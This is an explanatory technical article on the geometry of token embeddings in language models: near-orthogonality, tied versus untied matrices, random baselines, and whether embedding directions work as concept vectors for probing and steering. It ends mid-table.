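# Are token embeddings nearly orthogonal, and can their directions serve as concept vectors?

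## What are token embeddings, and what would it mean to read one as a concept?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a whole word, a word with the space in front of it, a fragment of a word, or a punctuation mark. A network can only do arithmetic, so it needs a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. The numbers start out random and training adjusts them, without anyone assigning a meaning to any single number.

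A token embedding is a list of d numbers, so it can be treated as a vector in d-dimensional space, and any two embeddings have an angle between them. In many models, almost any two are nearly perpendicular. Researchers have also found directions in the same space that correspond to concepts such as gender or kindness. Whether each token's vector can be treated as a separate concept depends on which vector one means (most models have two per token) and on what it means for a direction to correspond to a concept.

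### From text to prediction

A tokeniser is a program that splits text into tokens and replaces each token with an integer ID. Developers build it before they train the model. In the text "They went for a run", the token " run" includes the leading space. The tokens "run" and "Run" have different IDs from " run" and from each other, and the IDs don't show that the three are related.

The model then looks up the ID's row in a matrix E, and this row is the token's input embedding. E has V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and d columns, where d is the width of the model. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical values of 30,000 to 130,000 for V and 768 to 8,192 for d. The lookup is equivalent to multiplying E by a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 at the token's ID and 0 everywhere else. One-hot vectors are all perpendicular to each other, but the rows of E can't all be,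 because V is larger than d and a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) gives the size of E as 537 million learned numbers for a vocabulary of about 130,000 and a width of 4,096.

A token has the same input embedding wherever it occurs. " run" enters the model as the same vector in "a run of bad luck" and "please run the program", and the layers then have to distinguish the two meanings. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the hidden state. Attention blocks add information from earlier positions, while feed-forward blocks process each position separately. After the last layer, the hidden state at " run" still contains the input embedding as one of many terms in the sum, but the model uses that hidden state to predict the token that comes after " run".

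For that prediction the model has a matrix U, again with one row of d numbers per token. These rows are the output embeddings. The dot product of a token's output embedding u with the final hidden state h gives the token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

P(token t) = exp(u_t · h) / Σ_s exp(u_s · h)

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. With only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

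Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use "embedding" for the final hidden state and "unembedding" for a row of U. A reader who takes their "embedding space" to mean the matrix E will misread the paper's results.

### One matrix or two

Some models, called tied models, use a single matrix for both E and U. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, Gemma and the smaller Qwen3 models as tied. Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters are untied, meaning they learn two matrices. Models are tied mainly to save parameters. The embedding matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a very small untied model, but only about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Tying can also improve the quality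 of small models. In *onóna* (2026), a 142-million-parameter model with a separate output table ended training with a slightly higher loss than its tied counterpart, by 0.009 nats (the unit of prediction loss).

In an untied model, a token's input and output vectors can be very different, so "the vector for ' run'" is ambiguous. Lopardo and colleagues compared the two in an untied version of OLMo-1B and found a mean cosine of 0.012, which is practically a right angle. Fitting the best linear map from one matrix to the other raised the mean only to 0.574. The single matrix in a tied version of the same model aligned better with the untied model's output embeddings (0.719) than with its input embeddings (0.525). The two versions had somewhat different training data, but the same ordering appeared between GPT-Neo and Pythia. Lopardo and colleagues attribute it to the learning signal from the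 output side, which they say dominates the shared matrix early in training. Results about GPT-2's embeddings are therefore mostly about output embeddings, and they need not hold for the E of Llama 3.

### Dot product, cosine and centred cosine

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the two lengths. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If b is doubled to (8, 6), the dot product doubles to 48 and the length of b doubles to 10, so the cosine stays at 48/50 = 0.96. Cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The model's output step uses the dot product, so a token with a long output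 embedding can get a high logit even when the embedding's direction matches the hidden state only moderately well. Comparing tokens by cosine leaves out this effect of length.

A third measure, the centred cosine, corrects for embeddings that all point in a similar direction. It is the cosine between two embeddings after subtracting the vocabulary's mean embedding from each. In a vocabulary of four tokens with embeddings (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0), every pair has a cosine of at least 0.98, so the four look nearly identical. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), in which every pair is either perpendicular or opposite. The raw and centred cosines can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether two tokens are related. Embeddings in real vocabularies can also lean in one direction, which is called anisotropy. In GPT-2 small, the output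 embeddings have an average cosine of 0.518 with their own mean, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

### What random vectors would do

Independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space typically have cosines near 0, so a cosine of 0.03 between two tokens does not prove that training separated them. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) shows this by taking two independent random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions and rotating the axes so that the first vector lies along axis one. The cosine is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation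 1/√d.

The cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.036 at d = 768 and 0.016 at d = 4,096. These correspond to angles about 2 degrees and 0.9 degrees from 90. For large d the distribution is close to normal, so about 99.7% of random pairs at d = 768 have cosines between −0.108 and 0.108. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives 1/√n, where n is the dimension, as the expected value of a random cosine, but the expected value is 0 and 1/√n is the standard deviation.

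In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which has 1.25 billion pairs, that 0.3% is still more than three million exceptions. "The embeddings are nearly orthogonal" can be true of typical pairs without being true of all of them, and the exceptions may well be the pairs that matter, such as "run" and "Run". The baseline also assumes that the vectors don't tend to point in a shared direction. If a model's embeddings do, the fair comparison is between the baseline and the centred cosines.

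### Features and directions

A feature is, roughly, something about the input that a network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network. They used the last, which they admitted is slightly circular. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) defined a feature more loosely as any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. This looser definition is the practical one for token embeddings because nobody knows in advance which properties would get their own neurons in a larger network.

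A concept vector is a direction that stands for such a feature. Researchers can use it to measure the concept, by projecting hidden states or embeddings onto it, or to change the concept in the model's output, by adding it to a hidden state. They can get a candidate from a single embedding, from the difference between two ("queen" minus "king"), from an average of many such differences, or from hidden states alone.

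The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions. Elhage and colleagues give each feature i a direction W_i and describe a hidden state as the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The idea goes back to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector near "queen". Such analogies are less reliable than their fame suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on the usual analogy tests but under 30% on a larger one.

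The claim that features are directions has a strong version (all features are) and a weak one (some are). The strong version is almost certainly false, since some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is safe but doesn't establish that any particular concept is a direction. Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how one describes it. In a small network trained on the board game Othello, linear readouts distinguished black from white stones with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when the categories were "my stone" and "your stone". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Linearity therefore has to be tested separately in the matrices E and U.

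### Superposition

If features are directions and a network has more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular to each other. This arrangement is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with a tiny network that compressed five features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When most features were present at once, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

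This scheme causes interference, which *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) calculates for the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so if features 1 and 2 are both present, a projection on direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1. Directions two steps apart have a cosine of −0.81, so the same projection gives 0.19, a much larger error. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. In thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d.

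This is why near-orthogonal embeddings interest people who study superposition. Tokens differ from features, though, because exactly one token enters at each text position, so the lookup never adds rows of E together the way a hidden state adds co-occurring features. Guha hypothesizes that the angles in E reflect how much overlap the rest of the model can tolerate.

### Three tests of a concept vector

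"This direction is the concept of kindness" can mean at least three things.

Reading a direction as a concept can mean that the direction agrees with human judgement. The test is to project the embeddings of many words onto the direction and compare the results with people's ratings of the same words. *Semantic projection* (2018) did this with older word vectors and found a median correlation of 0.47 across 52 pairings of a category with a property. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) applied the same test to the embedding matrices of Gemma 3 models. It built directions from antonym pairs such as kind–cruel and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7 over 28 scales. The test doesn't require running the model, so passing it shows only that the embedding matrix contains the information.

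Reading a direction as a concept can also mean that the direction works as a probe for the concept. In Levine's example, the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...", a probe for grammatical number is a direction whose dot product with the hidden state at "table" exceeds some threshold when the subject is plural. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing. The weakness of this test is that a probe can pick up correlated concepts. Park and colleagues point out that if the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for either French or male subjects could partly detect the other.

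In the steering test, which is more demanding, we add the direction to the hidden state and see whether the output changes as expected. In the example, "are" should become more likely relative to "is". Park and colleagues used the prompt "Long live the", for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". As they added increasing amounts of a male-to-female direction, "queen" rose to first place and "king" dropped out of the top five. A good steering vector should also change nothing else, which is harder to check because almost any vector will disturb the output if it is long enough.

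A direction that detects a concept well (probing) may not control the output well when added to the hidden states (steering). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two in three models at a fixed amount of disturbance to unrelated text. They tested directions ranging from the plain difference between the average hidden states of, say, positive and negative reviews to a version corrected for how widely the hidden states vary within each group. The correction helps a probe by turning the direction away from noisy ones. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) even reports directions that detect a concept well but push the output the opposite way when added.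 In several chat models, though, a single direction both predicts and controls whether the model refuses a request.

For output embeddings, part of the steering test's result follows from arithmetic. Adding c times u_t to the final hidden state, just before U, changes the logit of any token s by c(u_s · u_t). For token t itself and a positive c, the change is c times the squared length of u_t, which is always positive. So adding the output embedding of " run" always raises the logit of " run", and that increase is not evidence that the embedding represents a concept. To steer towards the *idea* of running, it would also have to raise the logits of " jog" and " sprint", which it can do only where their output embeddings overlap with its own. Near-orthogonality makes such overlaps rare. An input embedding in an untied model isn't even guaranteed to raise its own token's logit, because no step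 of the computation takes a dot product between the final hidden state and E.

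## How close to orthogonal are the embeddings of trained models?

How close the embeddings are to orthogonal varies widely between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, an untied model from Meta, about 95% of pairs of input embeddings are within 3.2 degrees of a right angle. The average pair is only about 74 degrees apart in GPT-2 and about 58 degrees apart in DistilBERT, an older and smaller model than Llama. Tied models tend to have smaller angles, though there are exceptions in both directions.

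### All pairs in older models

Luisto computed the cosine between the input embeddings of every pair of different tokens in each of 13 older models. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which makes about 1.26 billion cosines for that model alone. Input embeddings suit this exhaustive comparison because they don't depend on context. Comparing hidden states would require choosing texts to run through the model, and the choice would affect the result.

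The average cosine was 0.27 in GPT-2, 0.02 in RoBERTa-base and 0.53 in DistilBERT. RoBERTa and DistilBERT are variants of BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. All three models have a width of 768, so they share the same random baseline, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.036. GPT-2's average is more than seven standard deviations above 0, the cosine of a right angle. The middle half of GPT-2's cosines lies between 0.235 and 0.302, so the high average isn't due to a few extreme pairs.

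The cosines for GPT-2 and RoBERTa-base have the same standard deviation, 0.054, but GPT-2's whole distribution is shifted upward by 0.25.

Such a shift is what one gets when all the vectors share a direction. To see why, scale every embedding to length 1, call the results û, and add up all V of them. The squared length of the sum contains V ones (each vector with itself) and one cosine for every ordered pair of different tokens:

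‖Σ û_i‖² = V + V(V − 1) × (average cosine)

With a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's, the average cosine between pairs of embeddings is practically the squared length of the mean unit vector. A squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine can't be lower than −1/(V − 1), where V is the vocabulary size. This limit is about −0.00002 for GPT-2. The length of GPT-2's mean unit vector is √0.27 = 0.52, which agrees well with the average cosine of 0.518 between its embeddings and their mean.

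The average cosine can therefore be well above zero but not well below it, which makes it less surprising that almost all of Luisto's models have mostly positive cosines. Guha found a slight positive shift even in newer, nearly orthogonal models, and suggests that training works against negative cosines because they make it harder for attention layers to match queries with keys. That may be so, but the shift can occur without this effect, because any direction the embeddings share raises the average.

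Luisto interprets the positive averages as a sign that the models find similarities between almost any two tokens. The shape of the distributions favours a duller reading. When Luisto subtracted each model's average and divided by its standard deviation, the curves nearly coincided with each other and with the normal curve. A constant lean plus unstructured scatter would produce exactly that. (The match concerns the bulk of the pairs. A few thousand unusual ones, such as "run" and "Run", would be invisible in a plot of a billion.)

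Tying and width don't explain all the differences between these models. Lopardo and colleagues list GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa as tied, yet RoBERTa-base averages 0.02 and RoBERTa-large, which is wider, averages 0.32. The two versions of BERT-base have the same width, but the one that keeps capital letters averages 0.14 and the one that doesn't averages 0.44. The vocabulary, training text or training settings evidently matter too.

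### Two groups among newer models

Guha made the same kind of comparison for 45 newer models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The published table lists each model's mean cosine plus two standard deviations. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, about 97.7% of pairs fall below this value. Guha offers it as a rough threshold between accidental similarity and meaningful similarity, such as that between "cat" and "cats".

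The models fall into two groups. In 31 of them the value is below 0.1, ranging from 0.044 in Llama 3.1 70B to just under 0.1 in Llama 2 70B. In the other 14 it is above 0.2, with the lowest value, 0.202, in Gemma 3 1B.

Luisto's figures allow the same calculation for the older models. For GPT-2 it gives 0.27 + 2 × 0.054 ≈ 0.38, which is in the upper group and close to Gemma 2 9B. Ten of Luisto's 13 models are in that group. The other three fall in the gap between 0.1 and 0.2: RoBERTa-base at 0.13, T5-base at 0.16 and T5-small at 0.18. (T5 is a family of models that turn one text into another, for example in translation.) The gap is therefore specific to Guha's sample.

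The table below gives a selection, ordered by width. The values for GPT-2 and RoBERTa-base come from Luisto's data and the rest from Guha. The last column gives 2/√d, the value for independent random vectors.

| Model | Width d | Matrices | Mean + 2 SD | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | tied | 0.38 | 0.072 |
| RoBERTa-base | 768 | tied | 0.13 | 0.072 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | tied | 0.282 | 0.044 |
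| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2,048 | tied | 0.210 | 0.044 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 2,048 | untied | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | untied | 0.230 | 0.037 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | tied | 0.999 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | tied | 0.398 | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | untied | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | tied | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | untied | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,168 | untied | 0.059 | 0.024 |

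Even the models with nearly orthogonal embeddings are above the random value. Llama 3.1 8B is at 1.8 times that value, and DeepSeek V3.2 is at 2.5 times.

The 0.055 for Llama 3.1 8B describes typical pairs, since about 2.3% of pairs lie above it. In Guha's own glossary, a set of vectors is near-orthogonal only if *every* pair stays within the tolerance, so the embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B are not near-orthogonal at 0.055.

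The statistic also combines the mean with the standard deviation. A value of 0.20 could come from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10, or from a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.02. In the first case, pairs would spread out on both sides of 90 degrees, while in the second, most would be close to 81 degrees apart. Guha gives typical means of 0.1 to 0.9 for the upper group, so pairs in most of those models do tend to be less than 90 degrees apart. In GPT-2, the mean contributes 0.27 of the 0.38.

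Another weakness of all-pairs statistics is that they give every token equal weight, including tokens that never occurred in training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, inspected 291 open model repositories. They found usable tokens whose input embeddings had shrunk to a length below 10⁻⁶ in 35% of the untied models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and in none of the tied ones. In an untied model, a token that is absent from the training text produces no learning signal for its row of E, while weight decay (a routine part of training that pulls parameters towards zero) shortens the row a little at every step. Shortening a row doesn't change its direction, so these rows keep their random starting directions, and their cosines with other tokens are random too. Liu and colleagues found 251 such rows in OLMoE-1B-7B, too few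 to affect an average over all pairs much. In a tied model, training does update the embeddings of such tokens, because the softmax involves every token at every step.

### Width or tying?

Guha observed that most models in the upper group are narrower and most are tied, but left the cause open. Width and tying work about equally well as rough rules for sorting the models. A cut-off at a width of 3,000 sorts 38 of the 45 models correctly. Tying sorts at most 40 correctly, since two of the 14 models in the upper group are untied and at least three of the 31 in the lower group are tied.

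Width and tying are hard to separate because developers tie small models, which are also narrow. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models with a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens. The 3B model is tied and has a width of 3,072, while the 8B and 14B models are untied and have widths of 4,096 and 5,120.

The Qwen families follow the same pattern. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) lists the models up to 3B as tied and those from 7B up as untied. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the change comes between 4B and 8B. Guha's values drop at these points, from 0.210 to 0.075 in Qwen 2.5 and from 0.208 to 0.060 in Qwen 3. The models also get wider there, but in Qwen 2.5 the increase is too small to account for the drop. Among the tied Qwen 2.5 models, Guha's value declines roughly in proportion to 1/√d, from 0.360 at a width of 896 to 0.260 at 1,536 and 0.210 at 2,048.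 At the 7B model's width of 3,584, this trend would give 0.16, about twice the actual value. The untied models don't follow the trend either, since the value falls to 0.053 in the 14B model but is 0.061 in the much wider 72B model.

A better test holds the width fixed. Guha's list has five models with d = 2,048:

- Llama 3.2 1B (0.282) and Qwen 2.5 3B (0.210) are in the upper group.
- TinyLlama (0.063), Qwen 3 30B-A3B (0.065) and Qwen 3 Next 80B-A3B (0.074) are in the lower group.

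Both models in the upper group are tied. Shravan lists the Llama 3.2 family as tied, and PyTorch's functions for building the models, *llama3_2_1b* and *llama3_2_3b*, tie the matrices by default. The two Qwen 3 models in the lower group are untied, according to their published configurations. A width of 2,048 therefore doesn't prevent typical pairs of embeddings from being nearly orthogonal.

Total size does not seem to determine a model's value. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters, about as many as Llama 3.2 1B, and the same width, but its value is less than a quarter as high. This matters when comparing Qwen 3 30B-A3B with Qwen 2.5 3B, because the former has ten times as many parameters. It can be that large at a modest width because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its feed-forward blocks for each token.

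At d = 3,584, the value is again higher for the tied model, Gemma 2 9B (0.398), than for the untied one, Qwen 2.5 7B (0.075). Lopardo and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Machina and Mercer in which the untied Pythia models were less anisotropic than tied models.

Tying looks like the better explanation of the two, but this evidence is weak by the standards of an experiment, because the models at each width also differ in training data, vocabulary and training settings. The difference between RoBERTa and BERT shows how much such things can matter. No two models in Guha's list differ in tying alone. The tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B differ mainly in tying and training data, so computing the all-pairs cosines for both would be a much cleaner test than any comparison in the list. It would also be easy to run, because the weights are public.

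### The larger Gemmas and GPT-OSS

The only tied models in the lower group are Gemma 2 27B (0.090), Gemma 3 12B (0.086) and Gemma 3 27B (0.074). The smaller Gemmas are also tied, but they are all in the upper group, so something other than tying explains why the Gemmas fall into different groups.

The three models in the lower group are the widest, so width could explain their lower values, but the value doesn't fall steadily as width grows. From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, the width grows from 2,304 to 3,584 and the value rises from 0.351 to 0.398. Gemma 3 12B is only 7% wider than Gemma 2 9B, but its value is less than a quarter as high. These two models belong to different generations, so a change in Google's training recipe is at least as plausible a cause as the 256 extra dimensions.

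In Guha's list, all the tied models are in the upper group unless they are wider than about 3,600. This combination of the two factors doesn't deserve much confidence as a general rule, because it comes from the same data that it fits and all the wide tied models come from one developer. RoBERTa-base is an exception, since it is tied and only 768 wide but has a value of 0.13.

Gemma 7B, at 0.999, is an outlier even in the upper group. Guha suspects some peculiarity of the training or architecture but didn't investigate. Without the mean and standard deviation, it isn't clear how much of the figure comes from a shift in the mean and how much from spread around it.

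GPT-OSS, OpenAI's pair of open-weight models from 2025, is the opposite kind of exception. Both models are untied, yet their values are high, at 0.230 for the 120B model and 0.281 for the 20B model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) implies that they are untied. It gives 1.16 billion parameters for the embedding and unembedding together, which is about twice the 579 million entries in a single matrix with 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns. Width doesn't explain the high values either. Phi 2 is narrower than GPT-OSS and Phi 3 mini is slightly wider, and both have values of about 0.055.

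Guha's figures for GPT-OSS describe the input matrix. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about the output matrix by computing the singular values of three output matrices. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and orders them by singular value. The square of each singular value is the total squared length of the matrix's rows along that direction. If all the rows lean the same way, the first singular value is much larger than the second.

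Miyashita found a first singular value of 135 and a second of 23 in the tied Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a ratio of 5.9. The ratio was 3.8 in Gemma 2 2B, also tied, and 1.9 in the output matrix of GPT-OSS 120B. So the output embeddings of GPT-OSS seem to lean less toward a single direction than the shared embeddings of the two tied models, even though its input embeddings are in the upper group. The ratio is a rough guide at best, because long vectors count for more in it and it ignores every direction after the second. It also ranks the two tied models in the opposite order from Guha's statistic, which is 0.260 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.351 for Gemma 2 2B.

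### A token's input vector and its output vector

Guha's table describes E for untied models and the single matrix that serves as both E and U for tied models. The split between the two groups may therefore be due more to the difference between input and output embeddings than to tying itself.

Guha first compared each token's input embedding with the same token's output embedding in several untied models and found them largely orthogonal. Lopardo and colleagues found the same in OLMo-1B and Pythia-2.8B, where the mean cosines were 0.012 and −0.001. By cosine, for example, the input vector of " run" is no closer to the output vector of " run" than to a random direction.

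The two matrices might still arrange the tokens in the same way but in different orientations, like two copies of a map with one turned. Lopardo and colleagues tested for this by finding the rotation that brings the input embeddings closest to the output embeddings. A rotation doesn't change the angles between the embeddings in a matrix, so if the arrangements were identical, the right rotation would raise the mean cosine to 1. It rose to 0.440 in OLMo-1B and 0.456 in Pythia-2.8B.

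Part of that rise comes from the fitting itself. A rotation in Pythia's 2,560 dimensions has more than three million adjustable numbers, so it can partly align even unrelated vectors. For two matrices of independent random vectors, the best rotation gives a mean cosine of about 0.85 × √(d/V) when the same tokens are used for fitting and scoring. This is 0.19 for Pythia's width (d = 2,560) and vocabulary size (V = 50,257). The measured 0.456 is well above 0.19 but well below 1, so the two arrangements partly agree.

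The cosine between an input embedding and an output embedding is therefore almost useless for measuring how related two tokens are, at least before alignment. In an untied model, "run" and "Run" can be compared within E or within U, but not across the two.

Guha also compared the all-pairs distributions of the input and output matrices. They differ noticeably in untied models, and the distributions in tied models follow the pattern of the output embeddings. This fits the finding that tied matrices resemble output matrices. It also fits how the matrices change during training, since an input matrix that hardly changes keeps most of its initial near-orthogonality. In the untied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues compared each embedding after 20,000 training steps with its random starting value. The mean cosine was still 0.87 for the input embeddings but had fallen to 0.56 for the output embeddings.

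If this account is right, tying matters because it replaces an input matrix that changes slowly during training with one shaped by its use at the output. The untied models in the lower group could then have output embeddings that are much less orthogonal than their input embeddings. GPT-OSS is an exception to the pattern because its high value comes from an input matrix. Guha's per-model values don't cover the output matrices of untied models, so the 0.055 for Llama 3.1 8B describes only the input matrix E.

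## Is near-orthogonality learned, or does high dimension give it for free?

Near-orthogonality comes from high dimension rather than learning. Embeddings start out as random vectors, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Training then makes them less so. In all 45 models that Guha examined, the mean plus two standard deviations of the overlap (the absolute value of the cosine) is larger than for random vectors of the same width. Training could in principle bring the largest overlaps below what chance would produce, but the measurements give no sign that it does.

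### The baseline for 32,000 tokens

The cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.0156 at a width of 4,096. This doesn't depend on the number of vectors, but more vectors form more pairs, which makes an unusually large cosine more likely. The 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, form 512 million pairs. Among that many random pairs, the cosine with the largest magnitude should be about six standard deviations from zero, or 0.09.

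### The smallest overlap that any arrangement allows

A careful arrangement of the vectors might do better than a random one, but only up to a limit. For n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the Welch bound (1974) is:

largest overlap ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The proof uses the d perpendicular axes found by a singular value decomposition of the n vectors. Adding up the vectors' squared components along each axis gives d totals, which sum to n because each vector has length 1. The squares of these totals add up to the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so the sum of squared cosines is at least d × (n/d)² = n²/d. The vectors paired with themselves contribute n of this. The n(n − 1) pairs of different vectors therefore contribute at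 least n²/d − n, an average of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)) per pair.

The proof sets a lower limit on the root-mean-square overlap, a kind of typical value. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root mean square, so the limit applies to it as well.

Training cannot make typical pairs of tokens noticeably more orthogonal than random vectors are. For 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible typical overlap is 0.0146, which is only about 7% below the 0.0156 of random vectors. With 130,000 tokens in the same number of dimensions, the largest possible reduction is less than 2%.

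The largest overlap can be reduced much more than the typical one. Among 32,000 random vectors, it is about six times the floor. To reach the floor exactly, every pair would need the same overlap, which is possible only if n is at most d(d + 1)/2, or about 8.4 million vectors at this width. Even then, such an arrangement may not exist. Luisto tested simple methods for reducing the largest overlap, including one that starts with random vectors and repeatedly nudges them apart. The best set of 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions had a largest overlap of 0.082, compared with about 0.2 for a random set of that size. The typical overlap for the same number of vectors and dimensions can't fall by more than 5%.

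### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

To explain why so many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a model, people usually cite Johnson and Lindenstrauss's 1984 lemma. By this lemma, for any k points in a space with any number of dimensions, and any ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into d dimensions that changes the squared distance between any two of the points by at most a fraction ε, as long as d is greater than 8 ln(k)/ε².

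To apply the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to tokens, we can start with one-hot vectors, which are exactly perpendicular, and add the origin so that the map approximately preserves their lengths as well as the distances between them. The mapped vectors are still nearly perpendicular. Solving the lemma's condition for k, the number of vectors, gives exp(dε²/8), so the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d.

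The lemma gives only a lower bound on how many directions fit, and at the widths of real models that bound is weak. Luisto calculated that for 768 dimensions and a tolerance of about a third, it guarantees only 13 vectors, even though 768 exactly perpendicular vectors fit. The bound is this weak because the lemma has to work for any set of points, and because the constant 8 comes from a proof that isn't tight (other textbooks prove it with 20 or even 200).

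Upper limits are no more helpful. Luisto compared areas on a sphere to show that at most about 10¹³⁴ vectors with overlaps up to 0.1 fit into 768 dimensions. The true maximum is between the lower and upper limits. Finding it is related to the sphere-packing problem, which mathematicians have solved in only a few dimensions.

### Does training pack the vectors better than chance?

Guha argues that it does, using Llama 2 7B as an example. The mean of the model's cosines plus two standard deviations is 0.0645, which Guha takes as the model's tolerance for overlap between unrelated directions. With this tolerance and a constant of 8, the lemma's formula gives only 8 directions.

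To test whether the constant explained the low estimate, Guha generated 1,000 random sets of directions for each of several combinations of set size and dimension. For each combination, Guha measured the largest overlap between any two directions in each set and recorded the smallest of these values. A constant of 3.03 fitted the results closely. With that constant, the estimate for Llama 2 7B rises to 277 directions, still far below the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Guha concludes that training has produced arrangements "packing far more near-orthogonal directions than random chance allows".

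The counts of 277 random vectors and 32,000 trained embeddings aren't directly comparable, because the 277 applies only if all 38,226 pairs among those vectors stay within 0.0645. The trained embeddings don't meet that condition. By construction, roughly 2.3% of their pairs exceed 0.0645, which in Llama 2 7B is over 11 million pairs.

Applying the same measure to random vectors and trained embeddings reverses the result. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions score 0.031, half the value for the trained embeddings. Among 32,000 random vectors, only about 9,400 pairs would have cosines above 0.0645, while the model has more than a thousand times as many.

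Vocabulary size can't settle whether near-orthogonality is learned, because typical pairs in a random set score 0.031 however many vectors the set contains. A threshold for typical pairs therefore doesn't limit the number of vectors.

Other models besides Llama 2 7B also exceed the random value. The closest to it in Guha's list is Phi 2, at 1.4 times. Guha also noticed that wider models tend to have lower values, and suggested that they might be trading capacity for less interference. Random vectors show the same trend without any such trade-off. In the Llama 3.1 family, the value is 0.055 for the 8B model, 0.044 for the 70B model and 0.048 for the 405B model, while the random value falls from 0.031 to 0.022 to 0.016. The 405B model is the widest of the three and the furthest from random, at about three times the random value.

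Training might still help *preserve* near-orthogonality. Guha suggests that it does, because embeddings that collapsed onto each other would interfere. In some models the embeddings do point in similar directions, which shows that training can destroy the initial arrangement, so its survival in other models needs some explanation. It may survive simply because the embeddings change little during training. The input embeddings of the untied OLMo-1B were still close to their random starting values after 20,000 training steps.

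### What is left of the capacity estimate

Guha went on to measure how well vectors can be packed when an optimiser works on nothing else. The optimiser minimised the sum of all overlaps raised to a power between 40 and 60, so that the worst pairs dominated the sum. The results, for up to 32,000 vectors, fitted a modified formula:

k ≤ d × exp(dε²/1.293)

The extra factor of d makes a large difference. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives a worst overlap of about 0.025. The table compares this with the other figures for the same number of vectors and dimensions.

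| 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions | Mean + 2 SD | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Welch bound | – | at least 0.0146 |
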